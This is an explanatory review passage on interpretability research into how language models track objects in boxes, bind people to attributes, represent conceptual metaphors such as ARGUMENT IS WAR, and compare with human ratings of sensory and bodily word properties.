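The larger model did better on all three types and made almost no mistakes with the peach. Both models are now old, and neither could write out intermediate steps before answering. Tang and colleagues found that some of the information about an object's state fades as more instructions follow, so they would expect written steps to help, because the information would have to last over less text.

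### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different change, swapping the contents of two boxes. For example, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and the task is to identify the item in box R after someone swaps the items in R and S.

Number the original pairs 0, 1 and 2. A model that updated its picture of the scene would now record the sock in R and the rabbit in S. Oh and Demberg propose that it instead leaves the original pairs alone and redirects the question. For a swap of boxes *i* and *j*, the redirection is

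ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for any other box *k*.

A question about box R starts with number 0. The swap turns 0 into 1, and the object with number 1 is the sock.

They tested this on two Gemma models from Google and two Llama models. They patched activations to trace the flow of information and found that the answer "sock" came directly from the place where the story first mentioned the sock, without passing through box R. Patching at the full stop after the swap sentence had some effect, but only for the box in the original question. A model that had updated the whole scene by then should have shown the effect for all three boxes.

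In each model, a small circuit reproduced much of the full model's performance. The scores below show how often the correct object ranked above the other two, so guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads, same number | Heads in circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 89% | 34% | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 91% | 38% | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | 71% | 34% | 42 of 672 |
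| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 84% | 38% | 40 of 1,024 |

These scores slightly overstate how complete the circuits are. In Gemma-2-9B, the correct object led the others by an average of 8.87 points in the full model's raw scores, but by only 2.76 in the circuit's. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit's lead was larger than the full model's, so some heads outside the circuit were presumably reducing the full model's lead.

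One group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B seems to select where in the text the model retrieves the answer from. Oh and Demberg took these heads' attention patterns from a story in which the answer was in the first pair and applied them to the rabbit-and-sock story, in which the answer was in the second. The model's score for "rabbit", the object in the first pair, rose by 6.79.

They then changed the number in the heads' queries from one pair's to another's. The heads' main focus switched to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. When they changed the keys too, so that queries and keys matched again, the focus switched in only 12% of cases.

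This is persuasive for Gemma-2-9B, but less so for the other three models, where changing the query switched the focus in 1% to 6% of cases, less often than a random change did. Changing the keys had more effect, especially in the Llama models. Oh and Demberg regard these as different implementations of one mechanism. They may be right about the redirection, but only one of the four models clearly matched numbers in the way the theory describes.

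Redirecting the question gives the right answer about contents, but it amounts to swapping the boxes' labels and leaving the objects in place. The difference would show if the boxes had other properties, such as color. Suppose the swap moves the sock from box S, which is blue, to box R, which is red. A model that redirected only questions about contents would still say the sock's box is blue.

### "Ann owns the apple"

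These mechanisms don't depend on one thing being inside another. If the apple belonged to Ann and the key to Ben, instead of each being in a box, a model could use the same numbers and look-ups to answer "What does Ann own?" If models do use them for ownership, the box experiments have revealed a general method of binding rather than a containment schema.

Dai and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point, though they don't compare boxes with ownership directly. They wrote short texts with several facts about each person or thing. In one, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They tried to predict two numbers from the activation at each answer word: the person's place in the order of the text and the relation's place. Berlin is [2, 2] because Jose is the second person and living somewhere is the second relation.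 Perm is [1, 2].

A linear method recovered both numbers almost perfectly from only a few dimensions in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. When Dai and colleagues plotted the activations on the two main dimensions, the answers formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. They call each position in the grid a cell. In older cognitive science terms, the cell is a role, such as where Jose lives, and Berlin is its filler. The role and filler stay distinct because the cell's position depends on the order of mention, while the city has its own word.

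Several interventions show that the model uses the grid. The question had the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", in which "Perm" indicates the relation and "Jose" the person. When Dai and colleagues shifted the activation at the example's city from one relation's number to the next, the original answer became less likely and the next relation's answer more likely. They also moved the activation for "Berlin" to different points on the grid. The score for "Berlin" was highest within its own cell and fell off smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's dimensions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random dimensions had little effect.

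The grid appeared in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, and in texts about countries, cities, jobs and objects. The structure is of the same kind for "Jose lives in Berlin" and "Bob works as a coach", even though nobody is physically inside a job. The answer to the question about Ann is therefore most likely yes, since there is no obvious reason why a mechanism that binds people to jobs and cities would not also work for apples.

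A grid fitted to one subject didn't always recover the numbers in another. Dai and colleagues improved the match by shifting the activations from one subject towards those from the other, and conclude that the grids have a similar structure in different places, which would be a second-order isomorphism. But their formula computes a separate shift for each cell, which would bring that cell's average activation to the right place even if the two grids had quite different shapes. Improving the match with a single shift for the whole grid would be more convincing evidence of a similar structure.

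The relation axis also reflects more than order. In one set of texts, Bob works as a coach but dislikes the idea of being an editor, a guard or a student. On the grid, the three jobs he dislikes were close together and apart from "coach". When the text described three jobs he does and one he dislikes, the grouping changed to match. The number for a relation therefore carries some of its meaning, which could include something specific to containment.

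If so, researchers should look for a schema more in the conclusions the model draws from a link than in the link itself. If Ann takes her suitcase to Paris, an apple inside it goes too, but an apple she only owns may stay at home. She can also own a purse without owning the coin inside it. The model needs more than a general binding mechanism to permit these inferences for containment and block them for ownership. Researchers could patch the representation of "in" from a story about a suitcase into a story about ownership. If the model then placed Ann's apple in Paris, they would have found something closer to a schema than an order index.

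### Nesting, moving containers and boundaries

In the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Oh and Demberg, objects move from box to box, but the boxes never move or go inside one another. Any relation that assigns each object to one place at a time would give the same answers, so these experiments don't test most of the logic of containment.

Nesting is particularly difficult for a binding mechanism. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the purse is both a container and an item. Dai and colleagues leave open how a model assigns its numbers when one object has both roles. To work out what is in the drawer, the model would have to find the purse and then use it to look up the coin. In CodeLlama-13B, the heads that find an object act in later layers, which may leave too few layers for a second search.

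Models can nonetheless combine links in some texts. Dai and colleagues used stories in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and "the person living in Canada is female". To bind "female" to the right person, the model has to connect Canada to the CEO. From the activation at the word "female", the grid identified the right person in 94% of the stories that contradicted gender stereotypes and 95% of those that fitted them, so stereotyped word associations can't explain the result. But "Canada" comes before "female" in the description, which gives the model time to find the CEO first. A question about the drawer gives it less time to make the connection.

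Rajpal and colleagues' experiments with nested boxes show that a model can sometimes answer questions about where an object is, but not how it does so. An intervention could help explain this. Suppose researchers edited the model's activations to change only the purse's link, placing the purse in a suitcase instead of the drawer. If the model follows the links when it answers, it should now place the coin in the suitcase too, even though the coin's own link is unchanged. If it had already recorded that the coin was in the drawer, it should still answer "the drawer".

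Moving a container tests a similar chain. After "Mia takes box A to the kitchen", the apple in box A is in the kitchen. A model without a running list could get this right by linking the apple to the box and the box to the kitchen, without ever updating the apple's location. Following links in the same way would give the wrong answer for "The apple belongs to Ann. Ann goes to the kitchen." If a model puts both apples in the kitchen, it has a general tendency to follow links. If it moves only the apple in the box, it treats containment differently from ownership, and researchers could then search for the heads or directions responsible.

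Binding is least useful for explaining boundaries, which the human schema depends on. *When “in” overrides “near”*, a study of human perception, starts from the observation that people don't normally describe an object inside a box as near the box. In a task that didn't depend on language, participants judged circles in simple displays with one or more edges, and perceiving containment interfered with their judgments of proximity. An order index has no edges, so it gives no reason to expect such an effect.

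Researchers could give a language model a similar test in words. A coin lies 30 centimetres from the centre of a chalk circle with a radius of 20 centimetres. Someone then redraws the circle around the same centre with a radius of 40 centimetres, so the coin is now inside, although it hasn't moved. The model can't answer by looking up which object the text has paired with which place. If an intervention on its representation of "in the purse" also changed its answer about the circle, the model would be using one representation for both a familiar container and a boundary drawn around an object.

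Models that accept images at least have mechanisms for finding an object's edges. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, studied how such models name an object in a picture and predict the rectangle that encloses it. Each task depended on a very small set of attention heads, concentrated in the early to middle layers of the model LLaVA and the middle to late layers of the model InternVL. The two tasks shared some early processing but used largely different heads. However, the rectangle marks only where a single object ends, so a model can predict it correctly without representing one thing as inside another.

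## Whether metaphors carry spatial structure into abstract concepts

The test of abstract reuse concerns the strongest claim of image schema theory, that patterns learned through the body organise abstract thought. According to this claim, people reason about prices or promises with the same container and path schemas they used when learning to get around a room, and don't just describe abstract things in spatial words.

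In the theory, conceptual metaphors make the connection by mapping a source domain, such as journeys, to a target domain, such as love. In LOVE IS A JOURNEY, the relationship corresponds to a vehicle and the lovers to its passengers. Lakoff (1993) uses this mapping to explain why listeners immediately understand a song about driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love. They know that fast driving is exciting and dangerous, and they infer the same about the relationship. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (2026) points out that the journey domain itself presupposes something simpler, the image schema of motion.

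### The invariance principle

In *The Invariance Hypothesis*, Lakoff (1990) proposed that a metaphor preserves the image-schematic structure of whatever part of the source domain it maps. For example, the inside of a container maps to an inside, its boundary to a boundary, and the start of a path to a start. In the later version, the invariance principle, the target domain's own structure limits what is preserved.

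Inferences that depend on the spatial structure then carry over too. A driver going from San Francisco to New York who has reached Chicago has already been to Denver, but not to Pittsburgh. Someone with exactly $50 in the bank has $40 and $30, but not $60. Lakoff argues that the two conclusions have the same form because people understand linear scales as paths. He derives the syllogism about Socrates from nested containers in the same way. In 1990 he had concluded that at least some abstract reasoning, and perhaps all of it, is a metaphorical version of reasoning with images. He listed time, causes, purposes and quantities among the cases.

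Lakoff sees metaphor as a neural mechanism that adapts the systems for sensing and moving to abstract reasoning (Edge, 1999). On this view, a text-only network could share the structure that metaphors carry into abstract concepts, but not the mechanism, because it has no systems for sensing or moving to adapt.

The invariance principle is hard to refute. If you give someone a book, she has it afterwards, but if you give her a kick, she doesn't have the kick afterwards. Lakoff explains that actions stop existing once they are over, and that this fact about the target domain overrides the mapping. The explanation is sensible, but it means that a failure to carry structure over doesn't count against the principle, even though a success counts for it. Brugman (1990), in *What is the Invariance Hypothesis?*, asked when a mapping has to preserve the properties of the source and the target, and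 Turner (1990), in *Aspects of the invariance hypothesis*, reports that he and Lakoff had developed what looked like two different versions. Anyone testing a network therefore has to specify in advance which parts of two domains should match.

Lakoff also considers an explanation without metaphor, in which paths and scales are both instances of a single, more abstract schema. He accepts that the inferences alone would fit either explanation, but he rejects the one without metaphor because of the vocabulary. "Ahead of" is basically about the direction a head faces, so he argues that people who say John is ahead of Bill in intelligence must be borrowing a spatial term.

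### Comparing patterns of differences

The idea of a second-order isomorphism, a match between two patterns of relations, goes back to a 1970 paper by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. They argued that since a square is more like a rectangle than a green flash, its mental representation only has to be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, and doesn't have to be square itself.

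Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for matches of this kind between distant domains in language models. Their method has no learned parameters:

1. Collect 72 pairs of short texts for each concept, one that features the concept and one that doesn't. Average the model's activations over each set, subtract, and rescale the result to length one. This gives a vector for steering the model towards the concept.
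2. Subtract the vectors within a domain to get "moves", for example m(tiny→huge) = v(huge) − v(tiny). Whatever the two concepts have in common cancels.
3. Measure the distance between every two moves in the same domain, as 1 minus their cosine.
4. Compare the two domains' lists of distances with Spearman's rank correlation.
5. Shuffle which concept in one domain goes with which in the other, and repeat the comparison many times. The match counts if fewer than 5% of the shuffled pairings do as well as the real one.

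At no point does the main comparison measure an angle between a vector from one domain and a vector from the other.

For example, the size words tiny, small, large and huge can be paired with the importance words trivial, minor, important and crucial. All the vectors have length one, so if each domain had only two dimensions, its words would lie on a circle and each word's position would be an angle. The size words might be at 0°, 20°, 60° and 90° on their circle, and the importance words at 0°, 30°, 50° and 90° on theirs.

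A move between two words is then a straight line between two points on the circle. Its direction is the average of the two points' angles plus 90°. The table leaves out the 90° because it is the same for every move.

| Move | Direction, size | Direction, importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tiny→small, trivial→minor | 10° | 15° |
| tiny→large, trivial→important | 30° | 25° |
| tiny→huge, trivial→crucial | 45° | 45° |
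| small→large, minor→important | 40° | 40° |
| small→huge, minor→crucial | 55° | 60° |
| large→huge, important→crucial | 75° | 70° |

The six moves form 15 pairs. For size, tiny→small and large→huge differ most, at 65° apart. Their counterparts for importance also differ most, at 55°. The most similar moves are tiny→huge and small→large, which are 5° apart in both domains. Ranking pairs by angle gives the same order as ranking them by cosine distance, and the rank correlation between the two domains over all 15 pairs is 0.88. With a scrambled pairing (tiny with important, small with trivial, large with crucial, huge with minor), the correlation falls to 0.01.

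Rotating the importance circle by any angle, or placing it in dimensions that the size words don't use, would leave the 0.88 unchanged. Matching moves can therefore be at right angles to each other even when the patterns agree. A real test would need more than four words, because four allow only 24 pairings, so even a perfect match would have a one in 24 probability of occurring by chance.

### Water and thermometers

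Cowley and colleagues first tried the method on temperature in the small model Gemma-2-2b-it. One domain had 18 expressions for water, from snow and ice to boiling water and steam, and the other had Celsius readings. Going from icy water to boiling water, for instance, corresponds to going from 1 °C to 100 °C. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the thermometer texts contained none of the water expressions.

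At layer 10, the correlation between the two patterns was 0.62. Shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, and 5% of them exceeded 0.41. The shuffled average is above zero because two moves that share a word resemble each other under any pairing. Matching moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, so a search for one shared "warmer" direction would have found very little. A search through sparse autoencoder features would have done no better, since "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features.

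This is a clear second-order match, but it involves no metaphor, because boiling water really is at about 100 °C. The match may not even depend on heat. The thermometer texts used the same few sentences for every reading and changed only the number, so the differences between readings could reflect the size of the numbers. Repeating the comparison with distances from 1 to 100 metres would show whether the model matches boiling water with a high temperature or with a high number.

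### Size, war and food

Cowley and colleagues next tested the metaphors, along with comparisons between professions, in which a doctor corresponds to a lawyer and a patient to a client. They repeated everything on two much larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B. The table shows how many of the tested layers had a match that passed the shuffling test. For professions, it shows how many of the ten possible pairs passed.

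| Comparison | Examples | Gemma, 2B | OLMo, 32B | Qwen, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water and Celsius | icy water and 1 °C | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| IMPORTANCE IS SIZE | tiny and negligible, colossal and momentous | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| ARGUMENT IS WAR | attack and criticise, surrender and concede | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| IDEAS ARE FOOD | digest and comprehend, stale and unoriginal | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
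| Professions | doctor and lawyer, clinic and law firm | 2 of 10 | 2–3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All the texts used the concepts literally. "Attack" meant an armed assault, and expressions like "attack her argument" or "a half-baked idea" never appeared, so the match must come from what the models had already learned. This agrees with Lakoff's view that a metaphor is a fixed set of correspondences people can draw on at any time, rather than a translation they work out sentence by sentence.

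The result for IDEAS ARE FOOD is much less secure than those for the other two metaphors. In Gemma at layer 10, the vectors for one pair, "swallow" and "accept", never steered the model successfully, and the match was no longer significant without that pair. In Qwen, the match disappeared as soon as Cowley and colleagues removed the pair that steered worst. They attribute this mainly to the small number of concepts, but ARGUMENT IS WAR had one pair fewer, and in Gemma its match survived the removal of nearly a third of its pairs at every layer.

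The raw correlations between professions were high (0.84 for medicine and law), but shuffled pairings often did as well. This is puzzling, because the analogy between a doctor and a lawyer is closer than the one between a weapon and a piece of evidence. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are too close to each other, so other similarities obscure the correspondence between roles. With only six roles per profession, the test also had less statistical power than the one for metaphors.

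ARGUMENT IS WAR is probably the best evidence in the study, since its concepts don't form a simple scale. But they do differ in type. In war, "attack", "retreat" and "surrender" are actions, while an ally is a person and a weapon is a thing. In argument, "criticise", "back down" and "concede" are actions, a supporter is a person, and evidence is at least a noun. A move from an action to a person might look similar in any domain, without any metaphor. Most shuffles mix the types, so the real pairing would beat them for that reason alone. The professions also matched in type, with people, places and documents in the same roles, and most of them failed, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Shuffling actions only with other actions would test it more directly.

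The results also held in two larger models, so they are unlikely to be specific to Gemma. But Cowley and colleagues used the same texts for all three models, so problems with the texts could still have affected the results.

### Any two scales might match

IMPORTANCE IS SIZE held up at every layer in every model, but it also has the simplest alternative explanation, which is that any two ordered scales may match. If baby, child, adult and pensioner replaced the importance words at the same points on the circle in the worked example, the correlation with size would still be 0.88, because the calculation doesn't use the words' meanings. Even the reverse pairing, tiny with crucial and huge with trivial, gives 0.82, because an arc looks much the same from either end.

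Language models arrange many kinds of words in order internally. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all three, a word's rank correlated with its position along one of the main axes of variation, most strongly for digits (0.81) and most weakly for months (0.41).

Cowley and colleagues may also have strengthened the order. They generated their texts with another language model, which tended to use "massive" for both "sizable" and "colossal". To prevent this, they gave it the words just below and just above each word on its own scale. They did not reveal the pairing, since they never mentioned the other scale, but this may have made both sets of texts more neatly ordered than ordinary writing.

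Shuffling can't resolve the objection. Almost every shuffle breaks the order, so any two well-ordered scales should match better than most shuffled versions do. The comparison needs an unrelated scale as a control, such as age, or frequency from "never" to "always". If size matches importance no better than it matches age, the result reflects order in general and doesn't support this particular metaphor. That outcome would fit Lakoff's view that people understand all linear scales as paths, but it would fit equally well with the rival explanation that one abstract schema covers everything that comes in order.

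The average cosine between matching moves partly answers the objection. For size and importance at layer 10 it was 0.23, while 95% of shuffled pairings stayed below 0.12. A backwards pairing would make this number negative, so getting bigger and getting more important share a little of their direction. The shared part could still be intensity, since "colossal" and "momentous" are both extreme words. In that case, other extreme words such as "ancient" and "boiling" should share it too.

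### Direction, use and containment

People talk about importance in terms of size and rarely the reverse, and according to the theory the spatial domain supplies the structure. Because correlation is symmetric, a second-order match between size and importance can't show which domain shaped the other, or whether word co-occurrence shaped both, as it can for months and kinds of animals. Studying a model at different stages of training could help. If the size words formed their pattern early and the importance words came to match it later, that would at least resemble the order of events in the theory.

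Cowley and colleagues also don't claim that the models use the match. They suspect that similar arrangements let a model compare domains with little computation, and cite a 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, in which attention heads aligned two distant sets of representations before comparing them. It is unknown whether anything similar happens with war and argument. A first test would be to change the activation for "retreat" and check whether the model then draws different conclusions about someone who backs down in an argument.

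None of the metaphors is about containment. War and food are detailed domains that include things like weapons and recipes, while the invariance principle makes predictions about much simpler structure. Size and importance come closest to that structure, because a scale resembles a path. A containment version of the test could use being in debt or in trouble. For debt, it would pair "enter" with "start borrowing", "leave" with "pay off", "trapped" with "insolvent", and "on the edge" with "barely solvent". These pairs would again need a control, because entering and starting to borrow are both beginnings, and many things unrelated to containers also begin and end.

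### One marker for metaphor, or a route for each word

Two studies have intervened on how models process metaphors, and their results seem to conflict. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) reports a general representation of whether a sentence is metaphorical. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) finds no such general representation, only a separate route for each word.

Li, Andersen and Lewis gave models short sentences such as "The welcome is warm" and asked for a label, "literal" or "metaphoric", after four worked examples. They then searched for a small subspace, with 16 or 32 dimensions, that controls the label. Write **h** for the activation at the full stop after the sentence, **s** for an activation (or an average of several) from sentences of the other type, and R for a matrix whose columns span the subspace. The intervention is

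**h**′ = **h** − RRᵀ**h** + RRᵀ**s**.

It replaces the part of **h** that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of **s** and leaves the rest of **h** unchanged. Training adjusts R so that the swap changes the model's answer as often as possible.

The adjectives came from eight domains. With a subspace trained on all eight together, the swap changed the label in 64% to 84% of held-out cases, depending on the model. For four of the seven models, the rate was about 80% or more. The next table compares this subspace with subspaces trained on a single domain and gives the range over the seven models.

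| Domain | Subspace trained on this domain alone | Subspace trained on all eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | 8–45% | 72–92% |
| Strength | 42–85% | 60–97% |
| Clarity | 25–52% | 41–74% |
| Light | 6–61% | 24–82% |
| Temperature | 8–84% | 24–90% |

Li, Andersen and Lewis conclude that the models have a general concept of metaphor. Because the pooled subspace had more training data than the specialised ones, they also trained a pooled subspace for Gemma-2-9B on a sample as small as the smallest single domain. It still did at least as well as the specialised subspaces in six of the eight domains, but worse for light and temperature. A subspace trained only on depth should work well on depth, but in Gemma it changed just 23% of the labels. This looks more like a failure of training than evidence about how the model represents phrases such as "deep novel" and "deep lake".

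The effect was weaker when the model had to generate its own explanation of an adjective. Even at five times its normal strength, the intervention on the subspace changed a literal explanation to a metaphorical one in 12% to 47% of cases, and a metaphorical one to a literal one in 9% to 19%. For an icy pavement, it changed Llama-3.1-8B's explanation of "icy" from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly", which is the right figurative meaning for that particular word.

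Tuomi tested four adjectives in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. A typical pair of prompts was "The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was" and "The reception at the party was extremely cold. The atmosphere was". He subtracted the activations at the last word and used the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the difference favoured. At layer 24, the literal side of "cold" favoured words like "Celsius", and the metaphorical side favoured words like "tense". For the other adjectives, the metaphorical side favoured words about tone of voice ("sharp"), intelligence ("bright") and mood ("heavy").

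The difference between an adjective's literal and metaphorical uses was fairly stable across sentences, with cosines of 0.64 to 0.88. Between adjectives, the cosines ranged from 0.03 to 0.58, with the highest between "cold" and "heavy", which can both describe emotion metaphorically. In the main test, Tuomi added one word's literal direction, at three times its natural size, to another word's metaphorical context. If the direction marked literal meaning in general, it should have brought out the second word's literal sense, such as weight for a heavy mood. Instead, the direction for "cold" made the model write that the mood was "below zero".

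This test shows that the directions encode specific subjects, but they may have little to do with metaphor. One prompt ends in "The temperature was" and the other in "The atmosphere was", so a model would predict different words even without the sentence about the ice or the reception. The difference between the prompts could mostly come from their topics, temperature and atmosphere. Removing the first sentence from both prompts would show how much of the effect remains. The evidence also covers only four words, with handmade prompts, in one model.

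The token readout does not rule out a general marker either. It only detects signals that resemble the model's vocabulary, and a signal that meant "not literal" might not favour any particular word. Tuomi himself warns that something missing from the readout may still be present in the activations.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. A model that labels sentences as literal or metaphoric must sort phrases as different as "a warm welcome" and "a deep novel" into the same two categories, so at some point it needs a common variable. That variable could represent little more than the answer the model is about to give. A model that only has to continue a sentence about "a cold reception" needs words for moods and doesn't need the label. A model could have both a separate route for each word and a general variable that it computes when a question requires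 one. Li, Andersen and Lewis acknowledge that their subspace may suit the classification task in particular.

The two accounts could truly disagree about the icy pavement. If one subspace reliably gives each word its own figurative meaning, the model has a general switch from literal to figurative, and the word determines which figurative meaning results. Tuomi's account has no such switch. Applying the pooled subspace to his prompts in a single model would help to settle this. If there is a general switch, pushing the heavy mood towards the literal should make the model treat "heavy" as a matter of weight; otherwise, the meaning should not change consistently.

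Neither study tests the invariance principle, since a model could recognise every metaphor without carrying any structure across. But Tuomi's interpretation of his results does make a prediction about structure. He suggests that a model represents a metaphorical use as the literal one plus a fixed offset that depends on the two domains:

h(metaphorical) ≈ h(literal) + v(source→target).

If the same offset applied to every word in a domain, it would cancel in any difference between two of them:

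(h(icy) + v) − (h(warm) + v) = h(icy) − h(warm).

Matching moves would then be parallel, a much stronger match than a second-order isomorphism. Cowley and colleagues found nothing like this between war and argument, where the average cosine of matching moves was at most 0.14 in Gemma. So no single offset turns "attack" into "criticise" and "surrender" into "concede". But those pairs are made of different words, and Tuomi's proposal is about one word used in two senses. He used only one temperature word, so we can't tell from his data whether icy, cool and warm receptions are spaced like icy, cool and warm water.

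## Comparisons between text-only, sensory and embodied systems

If concepts depend on the body, models trained only on text should differ from people most on concepts closely tied to bodily experience. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' ratings of words with people's. Others have examined networks that process video or control robot arms, which should represent space better if learning about it depends on sensing and moving. These systems also differ from text-only models in size, design and training data, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of having a body.

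### How words relate to the senses and the body

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's ratings of 4,442 English words with people's ratings. The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), adds two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The human ratings came from the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general properties, and the study used seven of these: valence (how good or bad something is), dominance, arousal, size, gender, concreteness and imageability. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a concept through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five body parts.

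The models didn't answer the Lancaster questions as worded. Their replies stated that they had no biological body and couldn't experience anything by sensing or moving, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each concept. The ratings therefore measure what a model can infer about human experience.

The table shows Spearman correlations between the models' average ratings and people's.

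| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the seven general dimensions and 0.57 for the eleven that concern the senses and the body. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's as closely as another person's did. GPT-4's did on all seven general dimensions, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models' ratings did on two to four of the general dimensions and on none of the senses or body parts. This benchmark is less precise for the senses and body parts, because only 105 to 196 pairs of people had rated enough of the same words.

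A further test compared patterns of distances between words, as Cowley and colleagues did for metaphors. For example, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. For the OpenAI models, the match with people's patterns was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general dimensions, and about 0.21 lower for the body parts. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for the senses, and no worse for the body parts than for the senses. The special difficulty with movement that the article emphasises therefore appears clearly only in the OpenAI models.

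Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for it. People may seldom describe in writing which muscles they use, or concepts of movement may depend more on actually moving. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations.

These ratings also have limited bearing on image schemas, because each rating is one number for one word and none of the 18 dimensions is a relation between two things. A model could rate very inaccurately how much people use their hands with a purse and still correctly predict that a coin inside it moves when the purse does.

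### What visual training changed

As far as Xu and colleagues could tell, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. If training on images helps, GPT-4 and Gemini should have improved most on dimensions connected with vision. The researchers measured how closely each dimension was connected with vision by correlating people's ratings on that dimension with their ratings for vision. The correlation was strong for imageability (0.69) and almost absent for taste (0.01).

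The strength of this connection explained about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% in how much Gemini improved on PaLM 2. The newer models also improved on touch, although they had no sense of touch. The researchers suggest that knowledge from one sense spreads to related ones.

The evidence that images caused this is weak. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has not disclosed. GPT-3.5's scores also look odd for a model that lacked visual knowledge. People's ratings of concreteness and imageability are both closely tied to vision, yet GPT-3.5 scored 0.71 on concreteness and 0.26 on imageability. The low score may be the result of misinterpreting the question about imageability. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, although it was trained only on text.

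### Free associations with abstract words

People don't normally rate concepts on scales, and models might draw on different knowledge when they answer freely. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested this with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for an abstract word. For "art", someone might list a painting, a concert, creativity or a feeling of awe.

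In the first experiment, the models listed four properties for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the answers into sensorimotor content, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. In the second, the models listed five properties for each of 236 words, and the categories were somewhat different. The researchers calculated the share of each word's answers in each category and correlated these shares with those for people's answers.

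| | Best model | Two groups of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free answers, first experiment | 0.37 | about 0.97 |
| Free answers, second experiment | 0.33 | about 0.91 |
| Ratings on 14 given dimensions | 0.76 | about 0.89 |

In the first experiment, the models gave many more verbal associations than people and far fewer emotions and internal states. They produced about as much sensorimotor content as people overall, but often attached it to different words. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. On the rating task, which used 751 nouns, larger models did better, and the best came fairly close to people.

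Some of the gap in the first experiment may come from translation, because the people responded to German words and the models received English ones. The second experiment has no such mismatch in the words and shows nearly the same gap, so translation can't be the main cause. Sorting errors can't be the main cause either, because the correlation changed by only about 0.01 when people re-sorted the answers of three models.

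The models' answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. Shared training methods and overlapping training text probably explain this better than the idea that networks converge on similar representations because they all learn about the same world. If that idea were the whole explanation, models should also converge on people, who live in that world. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned a human concept.

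### Features that barely affect the answer

Chlapanis and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 3 models to look for internal features that track the same dimensions. They wrote sentences that ended in nouns with known ratings, deleted each noun, and recorded which features were active just before the model filled it in. They kept features that were active for at least five nouns of one type, such as social nouns. They then recorded the activity of these features just before the model listed properties of each of the 751 nouns, and compared it with people's ratings.

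For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Searching through many features can't explain such high values, because with 751 words an unrelated feature's correlation would typically be within 0.04 of zero, and even the best of several thousand would rarely exceed 0.2. But a feature active for concrete nouns in general would correlate with colour, touch and visual form at once, and many of the features did respond to words outside their category. The match was weakest for the group of dimensions nearest to image schemas, which included space, quantity and time.

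Fixing a feature at a high value changed the answers in the expected direction. The share of sensorimotor properties rose by about 5%, internal states by 9% and social properties by 15%. In ordinary use, however, the models' answers still differ from people's.

This can happen because possible answers compete for probability. Suppose a model is listing associations with "justice" and gives "fairness" a score of 5, "courtroom" 4 and "anger" 3. The probability of each is proportional to e raised to its score, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The model connects justice with anger, but it mostly produces "fairness", which often appears beside "justice" in text. If it has to rate how emotional justice is, "fairness" is no longer a possible answer, and the connection with anger can determine the rating.

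Steering that adds 1 to the score for "anger" raises the probability of that answer from 9% to 21%. But the researchers fixed the feature at the same value for every word, so emotional answers would become more common for "availability" as well as for "justice". The correlation with people depends on which words receive emotional answers, so a uniform increase does little to improve it. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the steering as a check on what the features mean and don't claim that it closes the gap.

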